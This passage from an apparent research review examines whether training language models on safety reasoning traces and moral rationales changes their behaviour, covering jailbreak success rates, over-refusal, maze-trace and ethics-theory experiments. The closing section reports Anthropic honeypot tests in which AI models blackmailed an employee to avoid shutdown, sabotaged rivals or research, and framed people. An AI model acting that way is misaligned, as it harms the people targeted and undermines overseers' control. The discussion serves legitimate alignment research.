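| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 45.4% | 93.3% | 79.2% |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 55.7% | 94.6% | 89.5% |
| Qwen 1.5B Instruct | 81.6% | 94.1% | 94.9% |
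| Qwen 7B Instruct | 80.7% | 93.8% | 97.5% |
| Llama 8B Instruct | 85.0% | 91.4% | 97.7% |

The traces helped all three reasoning models and held back all three chat models. If the policy's reasons produced most of the benefit, they would probably have helped the chat models too. A simpler explanation is that safety data works best in the format a model already uses. A reasoning model trained only on answers may still write traces when used, and the training has done nothing to make those traces safer.

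### Short traces and checklists

Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, compared different kinds of trace on the same requests. They combined 200 harmful questions with 20 jailbreak templates to get 4,000 prompts, then produced six sets of responses:

- **Default:** DeepSeek-R1 responded without special instructions.
- **RealSafe:** R1 responded with an instruction to look for legal and ethical risks and refuse when they were clear.
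- **Improved:** R1 had to assess risks first and refuse immediately if it found any, without looking for another way to fulfil the request.
- **Short:** GPT-4o wrote a brief trace about whether the request was safe.
- **Template:** GPT-4o went through eight categories of harm, such as privacy and self-harm, and marked whether each applied.
- **No trace:** Every response was an empty trace followed by the same one-sentence refusal.

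Zhang and colleagues used a classifier to remove unsafe responses, then kept 1,000 examples of each kind, added 100 harmless requests, and trained four reasoning models on each set. They tested the models on 50 harmful questions, asked directly, reworded persuasively, and posed through PAIR. The table gives each model's average attack success rate, and the over-refusal rate and reasoning score averaged across all four.

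| Training data | Qwen 7B | Llama 8B | Qwen3 14B | Qwen 32B | Over-refusal | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 52.0% | 2.0% | 64.8 |
| Default | 38.0% | 36.0% | 58.0% | 31.3% | 1.9% | 64.0 |
| RealSafe | 14.7% | 10.7% | 13.3% | 7.3% | 5.5% | 65.1 |
| Improved | 6.7% | 6.0% | 6.7% | 3.3% | 7.5% | 62.7 |
| Short | 7.3% | 6.0% | 12.7% | 1.3% | 6.9% | 63.7 |
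| Template | 4.0% | 7.3% | 2.7% | 2.7% | 9.4% | 64.1 |
| No trace | 63.3% | 34.7% | 1.3% | 26.7% | 4.8% | 56.0 |

The short and template traces worked about as well as the improved ones, although their examples were less than half as long. Each attack success rate comes from 150 responses, so the gap between 6.7% and 7.3% is one response.

The choice of teacher mattered more than trace length. The attack success rate for Qwen 7B rose from 7.3% to 14.7% when Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the short traces, and from 6.7% to 14.7% when Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the improved traces.

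To explain why short traces did so well, Zhang and colleagues compared traces for a request to make the poison ricin. The short trace contains a description of the request, the fact that ricin is a biological weapon, an appeal to the model's duty to promote safety, and a refusal. The improved trace contains the same steps plus speculation about whether the user is curious or joking. Such additions rarely changed the verdict, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that a short trace gives an attacker less to exploit. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on a few examples and they did not test it separately. *Diagnosing Harmful Continuation in Answer-Correct Long-CoT Training Traces* (2026) links weaker fine-tuning results to a similar pattern, in which traces continue after they have already supported their answers.

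Training without traces did nothing for Qwen 7B but gave Qwen3 14B the lowest attack success rate of any data set. Zhang and colleagues conclude that safe decisions need at least a little reasoning, but the Qwen3 result doesn't fit, because that model became safe without traces. It did lose programming ability, with its LiveCodeBench score falling from 63.9% to 25.9%. Jiang and colleagues saw the same trade-off.

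Zhang and colleagues also tested STAR-1's 7-billion-parameter model. Its attack success rate was 18.7% and it refused 34.0% of harmless requests, compared with 6.7% on both measures for the same base model trained on their improved traces. The comparison is weak evidence against citing a policy, because Zhang and colleagues' training data included jailbreak templates and some XSTest requests, though not the ones in the test. Without the 100 harmless requests in that data, over-refusal on Qwen 7B rose as high as 54.7%.

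### Hesitation in the training data

The content of the traces did matter in one respect. Zhang and colleagues found that their safety classifier missed one risky pattern in the default traces, which they call weak vacillation. In this pattern, R1 decides to withhold the harmful information but considers going along with the rest of the request, for example by refusing in the voice of a character the jailbreak told it to play. Filtering removed most of the other risky patterns, but the share of examples with weak vacillation rose from 33% to 66%.

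They then trained Qwen 7B on sets of 250 examples. Removing every risky pattern except weak vacillation did not make the model safer. When they removed weak vacillation as well, the attack success rate fell from 45% to 21%. So a trace can teach a bad habit even when it reaches the right decision. However, the experiment removed answers along with their traces, and an answer in a character's voice may also teach the habit.

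The instructions for the improved traces have a drawback for value rationales, because they forbid the model to look for an alternative once it has identified a violation. In the tenant example, they would rule out the honest request to the manager. They suit requests for poison, where nothing deserves help, but would be poor for teaching a model to weigh competing interests.

### Traces from the wrong maze

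Zhang and colleagues' traces were all at least about the request. In the maze experiment by Valmeekam and colleagues, traces from unrelated mazes worked as well as correct ones. That result is much harder to reconcile with the view that the benefit comes from the traces' content.

The search algorithm behind the traces is A*, which here works on a grid of 30 by 30 cells. It gives each cell n a score:

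f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

g(n) is the number of steps from the start to the cell, and h(n) estimates the steps left as the horizontal plus the vertical distance to the goal. A* always explores the candidate cell with the lowest score. The trace records each time the algorithm adds a candidate or finishes with one. A program can replay these entries and reject the trace at the first illegal step, such as a move into a wall.

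Valmeekam and colleagues trained models with about 380 million parameters on 500,000 mazes. They made the swapped data by shuffling the traces among the mazes. The table shows the share of test mazes each model solved.

| Training mazes | Test mazes | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | Long corridors | 54.0% | 52.6% |
| Without loops | Caves | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| Random walls | Random walls | 56.2% | 89.1% |
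| Random walls | Caves | 62.1% | 95.4% |
| Random walls | Without loops | 40.8% | 45.8% |

None of the swapped models' traces was valid, yet these models usually did better outside their training distribution. For the random-wall mazes, the advantage held when Valmeekam and colleagues repeated the training starting from different random weights.

Models trained on a mixture of correct and swapped traces did worse than models trained on either kind alone. Valmeekam and colleagues infer that consistency matters more than correctness. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct paths did not make the traces more valid. For the model trained on correct traces for mazes with random walls, accuracy on similar mazes rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of correct solutions with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

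The same research group offers an explanation, which it calls speculative. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, suggest treating a trace as an addition A to the task prompt T that makes success more likely:

P(the model solves T, given T and A) > P(the model solves T, given T alone)

This inequality can hold even if A makes no sense to a person. Training could produce any text that helps the model answer better.

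### Where wrong traces stop working

Valmeekam and colleagues also fine-tuned a pretrained model, Qwen3-8B-Base, on 50,000 mazes without loops, with the traces written as English sentences. Swapped traces did worse than correct traces for all five types of maze, and worse than answers alone for four of them. These results conflict with the main experiment, although the paper describes them as largely consistent with it. On long-corridor mazes, the model solved 78.2% after training on answers alone, 99.3% with correct traces and 76.6% with swapped ones. On caves, the corresponding figures were 61.5%, 53.4% and 38.1%.

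*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, a September 2026 study by some of the same researchers, narrows the claim further. They trained small models from scratch on school mathematics problems in which each quantity depends on others. The number of operations measures how much reasoning a problem needs, and training problems had at most 15 operations. A model that always answers zero would score about 15%.

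| Training trace | All familiar problems | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| From another problem | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

Training on traces from another problem was slightly worse than training without traces. These models still solved nearly every problem with up to four operations, presumably by working out the answer without help from the trace, but they did little better than guessing on long problems. Partly scrambled traces helped a lot even though none was valid, probably because they still contained some of the right steps.

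It is not clear why swapped traces helped so much with mazes and not at all with arithmetic, but the difference shows that the maze result does not hold for every task.

Results from question answering are mixed. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) builds traces with two checkable steps. To say where a man worked during a certain job, for example, the model first identifies the time relation ("during") and then finds the relevant fact. The incorrect traces contain the wrong relation and the wrong fact but keep the right answer.

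| Dataset | Model | Answers only | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp (time relations) | Qwen3 1.7B | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
| CoTemp | Llama 3.2 1B | 44.7% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
| CoTemp | Llama 3.1 8B | 82.9% | 82.0% | 79.3% |
| MARCO (web searches) | Qwen3 1.7B | 3.4% | 26.3% | 20.3% |
| MARCO | Llama 3.2 1B | 33.4% | 33.7% | 28.9% |
| bAbI (short stories) | Qwen3 1.7B | 97.9% | 94.4% | 95.2% |
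| bAbI | Llama 3.2 1B | 96.5% | 94.4% | 86.2% |

Incorrect traces outperformed correct ones in only three of this experiment's seven comparisons, although Kambhampati and colleagues summarise it as showing that incorrect traces did better. In five of the seven, training on answers alone beat training on correct traces. An experiment can't show which part of a trace is useful when training on the whole trace gives no benefit.

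The evidence for tolerance of errors is stronger for long traces in mathematics and code. Kambhampati and colleagues cite a 2025 distillation study by Li and colleagues, in which a smaller model improved substantially when trained on traces full of incorrect mathematical operations. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026), pretrained models gained nearly as much from long traces that ended in wrong answers as from traces with right answers, and the result extended to science and programming. However, a trace with a wrong final answer may contain forty sound steps and one mistake, so it can be far less corrupt than a trace from another problem.

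*Shape of Thought* (2025) adds that model-written traces with wrong answers can teach mathematics better than correct traces written by people. The paper attributes this to the model-written text being closer to what the student would write itself, and so easier to learn from. If this holds for ethics, rationales written by a moral philosopher could work less well than clumsier ones from a model similar to the student. The same effect might also help explain why the largest teachers in Pathmanathan and Huang's experiment did not produce the safest students.

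### From mazes to moral reasons

These experiments give developers reason to doubt that value rationales work through their content, but they can't settle the question, partly because moral reasoning has no formal checker. A trace about the tenant's letter could be wrong because it falsely states that the manager agreed, because it applies a rule about medical records, or because it gives the tenant's need too much weight. A program could catch the false statement if the facts were part of the test, but people who understand the case may disagree about how much weight the need deserves. Researchers could ask another language model to label moral traces as right or wrong, but Bhambri and colleagues avoided this even for simple factual questions, because the labelling model's mistakes would get into the training data.

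Pretrained models have also already learned what the words in a rationale mean. A maze model learns what "close" means only from its training set, so if the entries never match the maze, it can learn to use them in some other way. Pretraining, by contrast, includes many texts in which consent affects what someone may do. A rationale that contradicts those associations would probably do more harm than a swapped maze trace, as the Qwen3-8B results suggest. Detailed argument could also be less necessary, since a model that has already learned the norm may need only a brief mention of it. The template traces fit this idea, because they contain almost no argument and worked about as well as the others.

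But nearly all the safety evidence concerns refusals, and deciding to refuse may take less reasoning than resolving a dilemma. Recognising a request for ricin takes one or two steps, like the short arithmetic problems that models could solve with irrelevant traces. The tenant's request involves three people's interests and an honest alternative. If moral problems are like arithmetic problems in this respect, correct content should matter more when there are more considerations to weigh. None of the tests of short and templated traces could detect this, because they measure only whether an answer is harmful or whether the model refused a harmless request.

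An experiment on dilemmas could borrow its design from *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026), which corrupts traces and answers separately. Its 361 training configurations include one with clean data and cover six types of error, two positions for the error and ten levels of corruption. The dilemma experiment would keep the replies the same and vary whether the traces gave the right reasons, reasons from an unrelated case, or a bad argument for the same decision. One teacher should write all three versions, so that differences in style aren't mistaken for differences in content. The test would use new dilemmas in which changing one fact should change the reply.

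## Traces that name values or moral theories

Most safety traces lead to a decision about whether to refuse. Some researchers have instead trained models on text that names the values at stake in a personal question or applies a moral theory to a dilemma.

### Values as things to attend to

The Meaning Alignment Institute's *WiseLLama-8B* (2024) is a version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fine-tuned on synthetic answers to questions that the institute calls harmful, heavy or exploratory. For each question, a stronger model identified what kind of situation the user was in, then listed what would be wise to attend to in it. The institute calls these considerations attention policies.

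It kept only constitutive policies, which are those that someone could find meaningful to attend to for their own sake. In the tenant example, attending to the landlord's trust could qualify, but attending to the chance of getting caught would not, because that matters only as a means to something else. The institute defines a value as a situation together with one or more such policies. The stronger model then wrote a response guided by these policies.

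The student learned to mark parts of its response with tags that name the situation and the attention policy. In the institute's example, a sentence about extreme sports has a tag for "forbidden thrills" and the feeling of being fully alive. The tags are explanations for the user, although an app can hide them. Each one comes before the passage it labels, so it could influence what the model writes there.

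The Meaning Alignment Institute published no paper and little evaluation of the model. Its post about the model describes a study in which 78 crowd workers judged responses to new questions. The study found that the model lectured users less and that participants considered its responses more interesting and novel, but the institute called the findings "by no means conclusive evidence". Because ratings of this kind measure whether people like the responses, they can't show whether the value in a tag shaped the passage that follows.

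### Three theories and 680 dilemmas

An and Du (2026), in *MoralReason*, used whole moral theories instead of individual values. They chose 680 dilemmas from an existing dataset, MoralChoice, in which human annotators disagreed about which of two actions was right.

Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned through every dilemma three times and chose an action each time, producing 2,040 traces. It reasoned as a utilitarian about which action would produce the most good, as a deontologist about what its obligations were and what it should never do, and as a virtue ethicist about what kind of person to be.

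An and Du considered starting from an action and finding the theory that best justified it, but they wanted the reasoning to lead to the action. Claude may still have sometimes settled on an action early. Claude alone decided what each theory recommends, so a "utilitarian" action in this dataset is whatever Claude chose when told to reason as a utilitarian.

In one dilemma, a police officer faces an armed abuser who is threatening to kill a victim and ignoring orders to drop the weapon. The officer can keep giving orders or shoot. Claude chose to shoot under all three theories. A utilitarian trace for this choice might read: "If I keep talking, the victim will probably die. Shooting may kill the abuser, but it will probably save the victim and anyone the abuser would attack next. So I should shoot."

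A deontological trace might read, "I have a duty to protect people under attack. The victim has done nothing to lose the right to life, while the abuser is threatening to kill and has ignored my warnings. Defensive force is permissible, so I should shoot."

Both lines of reasoning lead to the same action, so the action gives no evidence about which theory the model applied. Changing the facts could provide such evidence. Suppose the abuser is about to kill five people, and the only shot that would stop the attack would also kill a bystander. The utilitarian reasoning still favours shooting, but the deontological reasoning probably forbids it, because the bystander has threatened nobody.

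All three theories gave the same answer on 509 of the 680 dilemmas. An and Du trained and tested on the other 171, where one theory gave a different answer from the other two. In one of these, the choice is whether to kill a wounded enemy who will soon be able to fight again. Claude chose to kill as a utilitarian and not to kill under the other two theories.

### The alignment score

For each theory f, An and Du first calculate how often the model's actions agree with it:

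s_f = (expected number of chosen actions that f recommends) / (total number of actions that f recommends)

Each theory recommends one action in nearly every dilemma, so s_f is close to the share of dilemmas where the model acts as f recommends. A softmax then turns the three shares into scores that add up to 1:

score_f = exp(s_f / τ) / Σ exp(s_g / τ)

The sum runs over all three theories g, and τ is a temperature that controls how much the formula exaggerates differences. Suppose a model agrees with utilitarianism in 70% of dilemmas and with each of the other two in 50%. Its utilitarian score is 0.38 if τ is 1, and 0.79 if τ is 0.1.

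An and Du don't give their value of τ, but their results imply that it is below about 0.24. Two shares can differ by at most 1, so the ratio of two scores can't exceed exp(1/τ), and one trained model's scores differ by a factor of about 69. With τ this low, the scores magnify changes in behaviour, so a score of 0.96 does not mean the model followed a theory 96% of the time.

### Rewarding the action and the words

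An and Du briefly fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on traces from all three theories to teach it the format. They then trained one copy of the model for each theory, using reinforcement learning on 119 dilemmas.

The reward gives a response 3 points for choosing the action that the target theory recommends, subtracts 1 for choosing the other action, and subtracts 3 if the choice is unclear. It also adds 0.3 points for each keyword from the theory's list that appears in the trace, up to 2 points. An and Du give utility, duty and virtue as examples of the concepts involved.

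They tested the models on 50 other dilemmas, with a prompt that mentioned no theory. The table gives the An and Du scores for the best checkpoint (saved version) from each run.

| Target theory | Utilitarian score | Deontological score | Virtue score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 0.207 | 0.207 | 0.586 |
| Utilitarianism | 0.964 | 0.014 | 0.022 |
| Deontology | 0.265 | 0.657 | 0.079 |
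| Virtue ethics | 0.207 | 0.207 | 0.586 |

Training clearly changed decisions on new dilemmas for two of the theories. Training towards virtue ethics only lowered the virtue score, so the best checkpoint was the starting model. The deontological score peaked halfway through training and then fell. An and Du picked each checkpoint by its score on the test dilemmas, which makes the results look better than they would on a fresh set. The test dilemmas also shared their dataset and two-option format with the training dilemmas, so they are a weak test of out-of-distribution behaviour.

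A simpler rule, always choosing the second-listed action, could explain much of the utilitarian result. Claude chose the first-listed action in 398 dilemmas as a utilitarian and in 508 as a deontologist. Combined with the published correlation between the two sets of choices, these counts imply that the choices differed in about 154 dilemmas, and that Claude chose the second action as a utilitarian in about 132 of those. A model that always chose the second action would therefore match the utilitarian choice in roughly 80% or more of the 171 dilemmas. An and Du don't mention shuffling the options. Even if they did shuffle them, a general preference for drastic action might also score well, because the second action in their published examples is usually the more drastic one, such as killing the enemy or shooting the abuser.

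This kind of shortcut explains the deontological result less well. A model that always chose the first action would agree with virtue ethics far more often than with utilitarianism, but the deontological model scored higher on utilitarianism than on virtue ethics.

The same calculation may explain the failure with virtue ethics. Virtue ethics stood alone against the other two theories in only about 18 of the 171 dilemmas, compared with about 98 for utilitarianism and 55 for deontology. The training set therefore contained few examples of what distinguishes virtue ethics. The starting model's apparent preference for virtue ethics could partly be a preference for whichever action most theories support.

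### Reasoning or vocabulary

An and Du argue that the keyword reward can't teach a model to use the right words while choosing the wrong action. A wrong action earns 1 point in total even with every available keyword point, while a right action earns 3 with no keywords.

That comparison holds only when the model produces both kinds of response. An and Du's training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, samples four responses to each dilemma and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose all four choose the wrong action and contain zero, one, two and seven keywords, which earn rewards of −1, −0.7, −0.4 and 1. The algorithm then reinforces the response with seven keywords, even though its action is wrong. If all four choose the right action, their rewards again differ only because of the keywords.

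The keyword check also ignores meaning, so a trace that mentions utility only to dismiss it still earns the points. Two papers use better measures. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) classifies traces by 16 moral rationales, and *MoReBench* scores them against criteria written for each scenario, such as whether the reasoning weighs the trade-offs.

An and Du didn't report an ablation, here a run without the keyword reward, which could settle what the keywords did. Utilitarian and deontological training changed the model's decisions, so it taught more than vocabulary, but the reward for the action alone might have produced those changes. The model's decisions did not improve in the virtue-ethics run, which also had a keyword reward.

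Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *MET*, came closer to separating the two. They gave models a list of 37 "grounds" for moral reasoning, including ethical theories, value systems and ways of handling uncertainty. Each model chose the grounds relevant to a situation, then reasoned with them. Each situation came with a description of a character whose values determined the correct answer of yes, no or ambiguous. The researchers trained each model only on its own traces that reached the correct answer.

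Lee and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B in six languages using macro-F1, a score from 0 to 100 that gives each type of answer equal weight. Before training, the model scored 58.8 both with and without the grounds in its prompt. After training, it scored 62.8 with them and 61.4 without them, so most of the gain remained when the prompt named no theories. The relevance of the grounds mattered somewhat, since randomly chosen ones lowered the trained model's score by 2 points in Korean, Hindi and Malay. But they didn't train a copy of the model on answers alone or on traces without theories, so it is unclear how much the theories contributed to training.

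Training made the model use more of the grounds it had chosen. Annotators read 20 traces in each of three languages, and the average share of chosen grounds that a trace used rose from 52% to 61% in English, from 32% to 37% in Chinese and from 42% to 52% in Hindi. Lee and colleagues caution that this share measures whether a trace mentions and applies a ground, not whether it weighs grounds against each other. In some cases the trained model mentioned more grounds but never reconciled them.

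In one of the paper's examples, a fire chief let off-duty firefighters take wood from trees they had cut down, and the question is whether a particular character would accept punishing the chief. The character values both ethical public service and forgiveness for honest mistakes, so the correct answer is "ambiguous". Before training, the model chose ten grounds but explicitly used only two, both of which supported upholding ethical standards, and it answered yes. A trace that also mentioned forgiveness without weighing it could have reached the same wrong answer.

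### What theory prompts add

*Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models* (Chakraborty, Wang and Jurgens, 2025) tested whether moral theories help when they are only in the prompt. The study gave 12 open models, with 3 to 123 billion parameters, four kinds of prompt. The first asked only for a judgement, and the second asked for reasoning first. The third asked the model to reason from Schwartz's value system, a psychological list of ten basic values such as benevolence and security, and then from care ethics, which emphasises empathy and relationships. The fourth asked for first-principles reasoning, in which the model breaks the scenario into basic truths and builds a conclusion from them.

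The combination of Schwartz's values and care ethics was chosen because it had the highest average accuracy, 62.7%, when 32 pairs of value systems and moral theories were tested on two models. Moral foundations theory paired with deontology reached 62.3%, and that difference is tiny compared with the variation between datasets and models.

The table gives the average accuracy of the 12 models, calculated from their individual results.

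| Dataset | Judgement only | Reasoning first | Schwartz and care ethics | First principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value Kaleidoscope (does a value support an action?) | 68.5% | 72.4% | 73.0% | 73.8% |
| UniMoral (real-world dilemmas) | 63.8% | 65.7% | 67.0% | 69.3% |
| MoralCoT (possible exceptions to rules) | 58.3% | 61.6% | 63.1% | 67.2% |
| ETHICS (duties) | 59.1% | 63.5% | 61.4% | 67.7% |

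Chakraborty and colleagues estimate that asking models to reason raised accuracy by 3.6 points, and that asking them to reason with Schwartz's values and care ethics raised it by 3.7, so naming a value system and a theory added almost nothing on average. On the duties dataset, naming them made 8 of the 12 models less accurate than plain reasoning did. This is understandable, since care ethics is a poor guide to judgements about duties.

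First-principles reasoning gained 7.3 points without naming any theory. This result may be unreliable, because the first-principles prompt in the paper's appendix has a slot for the correct answer and an instruction to make the reasoning agree with it. The other prompts have no such slot. The printed prompt may be a mistake, since models that had seen the answers would probably have scored far above 74%.

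### Distilling reasons for a known answer

Chakraborty and colleagues then used two large models, Llama-3.3-70B and Mistral Large, as teachers for Llama-3.2-3B. The student learned from the teachers' reasoning and judgements, and an extra term in the loss rewarded it for reasoning that matched the teacher's in meaning. Its accuracy improved on all three datasets, and most with first-principles traces.

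The teachers were given the correct judgement before they wrote their reasons, and were prompted to make the reasons support it. The reasons are therefore post-hoc rationalisations by design, which is the opposite of An and Du's procedure. This keeps wrong answers out of the data, but it also gives the student more than 18,000 correct judgements for the duties dataset alone. Chakraborty and colleagues didn't train a student on the judgements without the reasons, so the judgements could account for much of the gain.

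In one example from Chakraborty and colleagues, the student seems to have learned to give a verdict that fits its reasons, while most of its reasoning stayed the same. Asked whether well-being supports removing a tumour, the untrained student wrote that removal could relieve symptoms and reduce the risk of death, then answered "oppose". After training with either teacher, it wrote almost the same opening, including its confused phrase about removing "a tumor from a tumor", but ended with a clear argument in favour.

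### When rewarding the justification fails

Reinforcement learning can also reward a justification for its overall quality instead of for its keywords. In *Training Ethical Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, Duarte-Vasquez, Thapa and colleagues (2026) tried this with Flan-T5-XL, an older and fairly small model. They first fine-tuned it with supervised learning on 3,000 examples from the ETHICS benchmark, which covers five approaches to morality.

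Gemini 1.5 Pro then compared pairs of justifications and picked the better one under each theory. A small reward model learned from these choices and scored Flan-T5's justifications during reinforcement learning. In a second version, a larger model, GPT-OSS, scored the justifications directly. The table shows how often the model's judgements matched the human labels.

| Theory | Original model | Supervised fine-tuning | Trained reward model | GPT-OSS scores |
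|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense morality | 52.0% | 62.7% | 52.3% | 51.3% |
| Virtue ethics | 55.5% | 78.6% | 56.4% | 56.6% |
| Utilitarianism | 33.3% | 96.9% | 32.2% | 33.6% |
| Deontology | 51.2% | 48.5% | 51.9% | 51.4% |
| Justice | 57.9% | 61.5% | 59.5% | 57.0% |

Supervised fine-tuning helped with four of the five theories, though the 96.9% for utilitarianism is misleading. Duarte-Vasquez and colleagues found that an option's position in that dataset revealed the correct answer. Reinforcement learning then erased nearly all the gains, leaving all ten results within 1.6 points of the original model.

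Duarte-Vasquez and colleagues attribute this to reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing the task well. They observed that the graders gave low scores even to good justifications, and they suggest that the model learned to write generic text instead. But their own comparisons count against this explanation. For every theory, the trained reward models preferred the responses from before reinforcement learning, by margins ranging from slight to very large. If the model had learned to exploit a grader, the responses from after training should have been preferred. It seems more likely that the training failed to raise the reward at all.

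The graders also had problems. For justice, the reward model scored the intended better justification higher in only about 6% of test pairs. Duarte-Vasquez and colleagues reported the reverse figure, 93.75%, because the supposedly worse justifications were more detailed. Rewarding detail does not necessarily reward correct moral judgement. Their result is therefore weak evidence against reinforcement learning on moral reasons in general, but it shows how rewarding good-sounding reasons can fail to improve decisions.

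### Why moral lessons may not travel

*Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) offers a more general explanation for poor results. Language models learn what words mean from the contexts in which they appear, so they tend to treat similar descriptions similarly. But situations that raise the same moral issue may have little in common on the surface. In the paper's dataset, kicking a child out of his own birthday party and hiding marijuana use from one's mother both fall under authority, one of the moral foundations (a few basic moral concerns proposed by psychologists). Liu and colleagues call this mismatch the pragmatic dilemma, because the moral meaning depends on unstated context.

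They first trained BERT, an early language model, to identify the moral foundation of a situation and, for comparison, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. With up to 210,000 training examples, accuracy on new reviews approached 100%. Accuracy on new moral situations did not improve on one dataset and barely improved on the other. Some of that gap may come from the labels, since people can reasonably disagree about which foundation a situation involves.

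Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B to judge situations, with or without first writing a one-word name for the moral foundation involved. Naming the foundation helped. It raised the overlap between Mistral's judgements and the reference answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.23 to 0.46 on the SocialChem dataset and from 0.07 to 0.31 on the other dataset, MIC. Writing a full rule first, such as "If you crash into someone's car, you should pay for their repairs", worked as well as naming the foundation on SocialChem, but slightly worse than giving no reasons on MIC.

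To find out how the models generalised, Liu and colleagues compared each test situation with a random sample of training situations. They scored each training situation by

S = cos(h_train, h_test) × P(judgement_train | situation_train)

The first factor measures how similar the model's internal states are for the two situations, and the second measures how well the model learned the training example. In 91 to nearly 100% of test cases, the model gave higher probability to answers from the training situations with higher scores, in effect basing its answers on how closely new situations resembled familiar ones.

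Naming the foundation made the models less dependent on very close matches. But in most set-ups, the ten most relevant training situations were no more likely to involve the same foundation as the test case. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models still generalise by similarity of meaning and have not overcome the dilemma.

The evidence for that conclusion is incomplete. For film reviews, only about half of the ten most relevant examples shared the test review's label, yet models generalise well on that task. A low share of matching labels therefore can't explain the moral failures by itself. The models tested are also much weaker than current ones, which may represent moral similarities that BERT missed.

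Still, the account identifies a step that value-naming traces leave to the model, which is recognising the issue a request raises. Once an absent person's consent is identified in the trace as the issue, the right decision may be easy to reach. But a model trained on examples of forged references might not recognise the same issue in an expense form that needs a colleague's approval.

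## Anthropic's experiments with responses that explain their ethics

Teaching a model ethics is of little use to a developer unless the model applies the lessons in situations unlike the training examples. To test whether a model would do so, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, in *Teaching Claude Why*, trained one on conversations about users' ethical problems and measured whether the model itself became less willing to blackmail someone.

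The work followed a 2025 case study of what Anthropic calls agentic misalignment, in which AI agents take harmful actions to pursue a goal or avoid being shut down. In the study's best-known scenario, a model handling a company's email learns that an employee is having an affair and is about to shut the model down. Models from many developers blackmailed the employee over the affair. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the 2026 experiments, reports a blackmail rate of up to 96% for Claude Opus 4.

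Scenarios of this kind, called honeypot evaluations, offer the model a tempting unethical action. Kutasov and colleagues averaged the results of three, covering blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. They mainly tested Claude Sonnet 4, which finished pretraining before Anthropic published the scenarios, so its pretraining data could not have described them. It took the unethical action 22% of the time.

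Anthropic's researchers attribute the Claude 4 models' misbehavior to a gap in their safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat without tool use. They think that when the model had to act as an agent, it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about AIs in dramatic stories. In one sabotage scenario, Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the AI had a name other than Claude, which fits this account.

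### Explanations in the answer, not private traces

None of the fine-tuning datasets compared below contains private reasoning traces, because Anthropic turned off extended thinking, the mode in which Claude writes a trace before it answers. When Kutasov and colleagues refer to the model's reasoning in these examples, they mean its explanation to the user of what it is doing or recommending.

The experiments therefore provide evidence about whether training on value rationales changes behaviour, but they do not show that training on private traces transfers values. In a honeypot transcript, an explanation may come before the model's next tool call and influence it, much as a trace would. When the model only gives advice, there is no later action for the explanation to influence. Training the model to write the same explanations in a trace might have a stronger, weaker or different effect,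 and finding out would require a separate experiment.

### Ten thousand refusals

For the first dataset, Claude wrote tens of thousands of scenarios with the same structure as the tests. Each gave the assistant a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as sabotaging a competing AI. The model responded to the scenarios, and a language model judge removed every transcript in which the assistant chose the unethical option.

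About 10,000 transcripts remained, totaling 30 million tokens. All of them showed the right decision in a situation very similar to the test, yet training on them lowered the misalignment rate only from 22% to 15%. Filtering by scores from the preference model Anthropic used in reinforcement learning was even less effective.

Kutasov and colleagues then used context distillation, with instructions about values in the system prompt. They tried instructions about honesty, transparency, established norms and deference to human decisions, among others. The best version combined several of these and described an assistant that opposes deception, admits uncertainty, argues openly against unjust rules and leaves the final decision to people. Training on the resulting transcripts cut misalignment to about 3%.

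Two published excerpts show how the transcripts differed. In one, written without extra instructions, an AI that assesses damage to fishing boats could sabotage a rival system before a comparative test. The AI spends most of the excerpt on its goals and the accidents the rival might cause, then rejects sabotage because it would compromise its integrity. In the other, written with the combined instructions, an AI could alter performance data. The AI describes the change as falsification, reviews its obligations, and plans to document the problem and object through proper channels.

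So the weaker dataset also contained some ethical reasons. The comparison is between less and more ethical reasoning, rather than between none and some.

The datasets could also have differed in size, because the judge removes fewer transcripts from a better-behaved model. Kutasov and colleagues checked this by cutting every dataset to 8,000 transcripts and repeating some of the measurements. The results were similar, so the number of transcripts doesn't explain the gain. But the datasets could still have differed in transcript length or in their mix of scenarios. If Sonnet 4 misbehaved nearly every time in some scenario, the judge would have removed most of the plain transcripts of that scenario, so the plain dataset may have had the fewest examples where the model most needed training.

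The plain transcripts also had little to teach, because Sonnet 4 would have written most of them anyway. Without added instructions, teacher and student are the same model, and only the judge's filter adds information. Suppose the model resists temptation in a share s of its attempts at a scenario. The divergence between the filtered responses and the model's usual ones is then

D_KL(filtered ‖ usual) = −log s

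For s = 0.78, this comes to about 0.25 over an entire transcript, which averaged about 3,000 tokens. A student that learned the filtered distribution perfectly would never misbehave, so a rate of 15% is still a failure to learn, though from a faint signal. The instructed transcripts gave a stronger signal, and would have done so whether the instructions added reasons or only improved conduct.

### Advice for a user with a dilemma

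*AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of recent research, points out that training on scenarios so close to the test can suppress the measured behaviour and make the evaluation less informative about anything else.

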